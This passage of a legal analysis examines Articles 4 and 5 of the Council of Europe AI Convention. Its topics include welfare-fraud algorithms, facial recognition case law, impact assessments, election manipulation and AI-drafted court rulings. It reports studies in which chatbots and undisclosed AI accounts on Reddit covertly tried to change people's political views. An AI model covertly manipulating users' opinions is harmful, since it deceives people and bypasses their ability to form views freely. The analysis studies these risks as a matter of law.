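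Article 4 would mainly add an earlier and broader review. It would not have changed the legal test in any of these cases. The SyRI judgment came after campaigners had gone to court, and it dealt with one piece of legislation. Under Article 4, a Party should examine its law on fraud detection without waiting for a lawsuit, and should cover every agency that uses such models. Because the article applies to the whole lifecycle, the review should also cover the choice of data and indicators, which is where the tax authority went wrong. *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, by the legal scholars Rachovitsa and Johann, argues that digital welfare schemes are likely to fall short of basic requirements of legality and protection against arbitrary decisions. If that is right, reviews under Article 4 would find problems in many countries.

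Claimants would gain less from Article 4. Dutch courts can set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty, but only if the treaty provision is precise enough to apply directly to individuals. Article 8 of the ECHR meets that condition, but Article 4 of the AI Convention probably does not.

The Convention also might not cover SyRI. The Dutch government denied that the system learned from data, and the court could not check this because it had not seen the model. If officials wrote all of SyRI's rules, it would not be an AI system under the Convention's definition, but Article 8 of the ECHR would still apply.

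### Facial recognition and the Strasbourg court

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is the closest the European Court of Human Rights has come to a judgment on AI. Nikolay Glukhin staged a peaceful one-man protest without notifying the authorities beforehand. The police identified him from photographs and a video on social media, then used facial recognition to find and arrest him on the Moscow underground. Russia defended the technology as a lawful and effective way of keeping public order, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Glukhin v. Russia*. The Court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022, but the Court could still rule against it because the events took place before then.

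*European Court of Human Rights*, by the campaign group ARTICLE 19, sets out the standards the Court applied in its judgment on facial recognition. A state that uses this technology needs detailed rules on when and how the police may use it, and strong safeguards against abuse. Live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, needs even stronger safeguards. Data that reveal someone's political opinions also deserve heightened protection. ARTICLE 19 welcomed the judgment and repeated its call for a moratorium on biometric technologies, but the Court did not call for one.

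For Parties bound by the ECHR, these standards are among the "obligations to protect human rights" in Article 4. They suit the language of result fairly well because they concern what the police themselves do, and detailed rules either exist or do not. A British case shows what a government might find when it takes stock. In 2020, as the Council of Europe table records, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. The guidance was unclear and left officers too much discretion, and the force had not investigated whether the system was biased by race or gender. But the judges agreed that the intrusion would have been proportionate had it been lawful. Britain could therefore keep the technology and meet this part of its obligations by writing better rules.

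The European Court of Human Rights has little case law on AI. In late 2024 its staff wrote that it had not yet had the chance to address many such cases. As of 2025, Stoyanova knew of no judgment on harm caused by an AI system, and the Court does not appear to have given one since. People must normally go through their national courts first, so cases about today's systems may take years to reach the Court.

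When they do, the Convention may matter more than Article 4's modest wording suggests. Stoyanova reports that another legal scholar, Jacques Ziller, expects the Strasbourg court to use the Convention to help interpret the ECHR. She agrees that it could, since the Court regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties for this purpose. She suggests that in some contexts the Convention's principles of human dignity and individual autonomy could support a right not to be subject to AI-generated decisions. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the Court relied on international standards that Turkey had not accepted, so it could perhaps use the Convention even against a country that never ratifies it.

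This is a good reason not to dismiss the treaty as empty, but it is a weaker defence of Article 4 itself. Because Article 4 refers back to the right to private life, it gives little help to a judge deciding what that right requires of a fraud model. The more specific principles in Chapter III, such as transparency and oversight, would be more useful.

### Impact assessments as measures

A Party that wants to do more than review its statutes could require agencies to assess AI systems before using them. On 28 November 2024, the CAI adopted HUDERIA, a method for evaluating in detail how a system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The welfare ministry in the example would begin with the system's context and the risks it raises, and consult the people likely to be affected. It would then judge how serious, widespread and reversible the possible harms are, and draw up a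 plan to reduce them.

HUDERIA is not binding, and the Convention does not require its use. A Party could still count it as a measure under Article 4, because the drafters accepted non-binding measures. It would rarely be enough alone, because HUDERIA is used to assess a particular system, whereas Article 4 also requires the surrounding law to work. For example, a ministry could carefully assess a system that scores benefit claimants in a country where claimants have no way to challenge their scores.

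The EU has a binding counterpart in Article 27 of the AI Act. It requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect and what harm could result. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It then notifies a supervisory authority of the results, but does not need the authority's approval.

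The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. A model that only picks claimants for inspection might fall outside that description. If the model is covered, the ministry could not rely on the exception for preparatory tasks, because a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk.

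Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, this duty would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this group of high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. During any postponement, the EU could not cite the assessment as a measure already in operation and would have to rely on other law, such as its data protection rules.

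## What must a state do under Article 5, and does it cover manipulation?

Article 4 takes its content from human rights law, but Article 5 has less to draw on. Some of what it protects is also a human right, such as a hearing before an independent court. Human rights treaties contain little, however, on how a state should divide its powers or keep public debate fair. In the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the drafters admit that "democratic institutions and processes" has no commonly agreed definition. They use the phrase for the basic features and institutions that all democratic countries share, and suggest that Parties consider the risks AI may pose to:

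- the separation of powers between the executive, parliament and the courts
- checks and balances among them, including effective oversight of the executive
- the division of powers between national, regional and local government, where a country has one
- political pluralism, which includes free expression, independent media, a range of parties and fair access to public debate
- free and fair elections and other meaningful forms of participation
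- majority rule that respects political minorities
- the rule of law and access to justice
- judicial independence

Parties "may wish to focus" on these risks, so the risks listed are only suggestions. But the list shows that the drafters meant the article to cover elections, which its text does not mention.

According to the drafters, Article 5(1) mainly concerns institutions and Article 5(2) mainly concerns processes. For example, Article 5(1) would apply if a justice ministry scored judges with a model and used the scores to decide promotions, and Article 5(2) would apply if a lobby group flooded a public consultation with AI-written comments from invented citizens. The drafters wanted "a careful consideration of risks" before anyone uses AI in sensitive contexts like these, along with suitable rules and safeguards. This is their most practical instruction on Article 5, and it brings back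 some of the prior assessment that was dropped from the drafts, but the article itself does not require it.

### "Seek to ensure" and "used to undermine"

The words "seek to" make Article 5 an obligation of means, unlike Article 4, which uses "ensure". A Party with reasonable election safeguards does not breach Article 5 merely because a disinformation campaign succeeds, but a Party with no safeguards does. Because states must perform treaties in good faith, measures with no prospect of working, such as a voluntary code that no company has signed, should not satisfy Article 5.

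The difference between the verbs is smaller than it looks, because much of human rights law also requires only reasonable efforts. The lack of an established standard for applying Article 5 probably matters more. A judge assessing an AI model used in welfare decisions can turn to decades of case law on privacy, but there is no comparable case law on how far AI may weaken a parliament before the state has to act. Stoyanova's argument that abstract obligations need not be weak is therefore more convincing for Article 4 than for Article 5.

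Article 5(1) also has a narrower target, AI systems "used to undermine" democratic institutions and processes. In ordinary English, "used to undermine" suggests a purpose, as does the French *utilisés pour porter atteinte à*. Two arguments support a wider reading, although neither changes that wording. First, the drafters' examples of threats include prejudiced decisions about individuals, which an official can make with AI without meaning any harm. Second, Article 1 sets the aim of full consistency with democracy and the rule of law.

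Article 5(2) has no such limit. It applies "in the context of" AI activities, so it covers accidents as well as attacks. However, it protects only "democratic processes", so it is unclear whether Article 5 covers unintended damage to institutions.

### Does Article 5(2) cover manipulation?

Article 5 does not contain the word "manipulation" in either language of the Council of Europe's signed text. The negotiators put it in brackets and then dropped it. The article still requires states to seek to protect individuals' "ability to freely form opinions".

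The drafters explain this phrase by saying that democracy assumes people have agency (the capacity to form an opinion and act on it) and influence (the capacity to affect decisions made on their behalf). AI can strengthen or threaten both. The drafters' examples of protective measures by the public sector are cybersecurity against malicious foreign interference in elections and action against misinformation and disinformation. They also warn of "manipulative content curation" in their commentary on Article 5, and cite AI's capacity for manipulation as a reason for Article 7, on human dignity and individual autonomy.

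It is hard to see how someone could form an opinion freely while being manipulated. In its 1996 general comment on the right to vote, the UN Human Rights Committee similarly wrote that voters should be able to form opinions independently and without "manipulative interference of any kind". *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that process.

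The Council of Europe's governments had gone further in their *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019). They warned that machine learning could influence people's emotions and thoughts, "sometimes subliminally", and threaten their right to form opinions. They encouraged states to hold public debates on where acceptable persuasion ends and manipulation begins. They said manipulation may be influence that is subliminal, exploits vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or encroaches on the independence and authenticity of a person's decisions. They also wanted voters to have effective protection against manipulation and comparable levels of information across the political spectrum.

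The declaration is not binding, and the United States, Canada and Japan did not adopt it. But the Explanatory Report includes it among the texts the negotiators took into account. This could support either side, because the negotiators may have thought that free opinion already included freedom from manipulation, or they may have known the term well and rejected it.

The first explanation fits the text and the commentary better. Article 5(2) therefore covers manipulation that interferes with how people form political opinions, at least in clear cases such as deception. It neither defines nor bans manipulation, and each Party decides for itself what counts as manipulation. Manipulation that only makes people spend more money is outside Article 5, because it does not affect democratic processes. Under another part of the Convention, as the European Commission notes, Parties should assess whether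 they need bans or moratoria on uses of AI that are incompatible with democracy or the rule of law.

### Free speech and political advertising

A government that wants to control what people read could misuse a duty to protect how they form opinions. It might label its critics' posts disinformation and cite Article 5(2) when it removes them. The drafters' commentary on the article supports action against misinformation and disinformation but defines neither term.

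Paragraph 48 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report answers this worry. The drafters did not intend Article 5 to "create, reduce, extend or otherwise modify" existing standards on any human right, and they give free expression, including in political advertising, as an example. If removing a post violated the ECHR before a state joined the Convention, it still would afterwards. The preamble also opposes the use of AI for unlawful censorship. However, this protects speech only as well as existing law does, and the Convention has no court that could stop an abuse.

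Paragraph 48 also supports the opposite complaint, that Article 5 is too weak. If a country's law lets campaigns target anxious voters with AI-written advertisements, joining the Convention does not make that practice a human rights violation. The country may still pass stricter rules, as long as they respect free expression, but Article 5 gives it little reason to think it has to.

The *Interpretative declaration of the Code of good practice in electoral matters* (2024) shows how much more specific the Convention could have been. In it, the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law for the Council of Europe, recommended that states prohibit and punish deceptive political deepfakes. It repeated this in its *Report on freedom of expression, prohibition of hate speech*. In its *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts*, the Commission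 stressed that voters' freedom to form an opinion includes access to the information they need, and that equality of opportunity extends to the use of AI in campaigns. It also wants online political advertisements to be identifiable as such, with a named sponsor and transparent funding.

"Freedom of voters to form an opinion" is very close to the wording of Article 5(2), so the Conference of the Parties could use these recommendations as a non-binding guide. In the United States, the First Amendment might rule out a ban on political deepfakes, and paragraph 48 leaves that standard unchanged.

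The text gives more support to the worry that Article 5 is too weak than to the worry that it will be used to justify censorship. A government could cite Article 5 in defence of censorship, but the article gives it no new legal power to censor. A government that does very little can point to the words "seek to", the flexibility over measures and paragraph 48.

### A chatbot with a hidden political line

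Suppose a company in a Party secretly instructs its popular chatbot to argue against a tax proposal before a referendum. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a similar experiment, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

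The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert version had far less effect, but it is the greater threat to free opinion because users do not know that anyone is trying to change their minds. A government that looked only at effects would regulate the open conversation, where people know that someone is trying to persuade them and can argue back. Article 5(2) protects people's ability to form opinions, and an open argument does not take that ability away, even if it changes many minds.

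The size of the effect still matters, because Article 1(2) ties a Party's measures to the severity and probability of harm. A one-point shift could decide a close referendum if nearly everyone used the chatbot, but not if one voter in twenty did. Other experiments have found AI very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report that AI shifted views by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen laypeople did, and 5.6 points more than laypeople selected through a four-round tournament. But Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations, so such experiments probably overstate the danger. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence of similar effects outside studies. For now, this evidence is a good reason to require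 disclosure, but not to restrict political speech.

The Party's duties regarding the company depend on its declaration on private actors. Once Norway is a Party, it would need measures that seek to protect voters from the hidden campaign. Ukraine, which chose "other appropriate measures", would still have to address the risk, but Article 5 itself would not apply to the company. The two countries might do much the same in practice, because the drafters accept non-binding measures in both cases.

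The declaration would not matter if a public body ran the campaign. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes a covert persuasion research project in which a University of Zurich team ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored their replies to users' apparent gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation. A public university should count as a public authority, so if Switzerland ratifies, it would have to apply Article 5 to a project like this whatever it declares about companies. The research exemption would probably not apply, because the accounts were already debating with the public.

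EU law has more concrete rules, but they don't fully fit the hidden campaign either. The AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That would be hard to prove when the average shift is one point. Systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote are high-risk, so they carry duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. This would expose a campaign that copied the Reddit accounts, but not a hidden political line in a chatbot that users already know is AI.

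The EU's regulation on political advertising may fit this case best. If a political party paid the company to promote its position, the chatbot's arguments would probably count as political advertising. They would then have to carry a label and the sponsor's name, so the campaign could no longer be covert.

### Chatbots that give wrong voting information

AI can also damage an election unintentionally. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of seven AI products before the American midterms of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the study, and the researchers took their questions from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day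 or skip a required step. On these questions, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

If this happened in a Party, Article 5(2) would apply, but Article 5(1) would not, because nobody used the chatbots to undermine the election. Voting rules are not part of "public debate", but Article 5(2) gives public debate only as an example of what democratic processes include. A voter who turns up a day late cannot vote, and so loses what the drafters call influence.

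The products also gave no usable answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The drafters had warned that AI could exclude underrepresented people from democratic processes.

A Party could do much about this at little cost. Its electoral authority could publish the rules in every relevant language and in a form chatbots can easily use, ask companies to link to the official page, and test the main products before each election. None of this restricts anyone's speech. A government that knew about such error rates a year before an election and did nothing would struggle to show that it had sought to protect voters. A Party's choice about how to address private actors matters less here, since a Party that prefers "other appropriate measures" could take the same steps. Article 5 would apply to a chatbot run by the electoral authority whichever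 option the Party chose.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation does not cover honest mistakes, and a general-purpose chatbot is not normally intended to influence votes. The EU would therefore have to rely more on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. That act should cover AI answers in a search engine like Google's. It covers a standalone chatbot only if the chatbot legally counts as a platform or search engine.

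### A court that drafts rulings with AI

Courts are public authorities, so a Party must apply Article 5 to them whatever it has declared about companies. Suppose a small-claims court gives its judges an AI tool that reads the case file and drafts a ruling. If the government secretly adjusts the tool to favour ministries, it is using AI to undermine judicial independence, and Article 5(1) clearly applies.

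A more likely problem is that busy judges sign whatever the tool produces. In their commentary on discrimination, the drafters say that people may trust machines without good reason and approve their outputs without question. They also list influence on court rulings among AI's threats. But nobody in this court is using the tool to undermine anything, so Article 5(1) fits poorly, and a dispute over an unpaid bill is hardly a "democratic process" under Article 5(2). Read literally, Article 5 may not cover this problem, even though its title includes "respect for the rule of law".

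Article 4 fills most of this gap. The ECHR guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal, and a litigant whose case no judge has really considered could argue that the state broke that guarantee. The Council of Europe's justice commission, CEPEJ, gives more practical guidance in its 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. Under the charter, judges should be able to review a decision and the data behind it, and the tool's result should not necessarily bind them. The charter is not binding, but a court could adopt it as an internal rule, and the drafters would accept that as a measure.

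The judiciary's own governing body would be a better choice to write such rules than the justice ministry, because a ministry's instructions on how judges may use AI could themselves threaten judicial independence.

The AI Act classifies a tool as high-risk if its purpose is to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, but not if it only removes names from judgments. The classification does not depend on whether anyone intends to harm the courts, so it covers the overworked judge's drafting tool much more clearly than Article 5(1) does.
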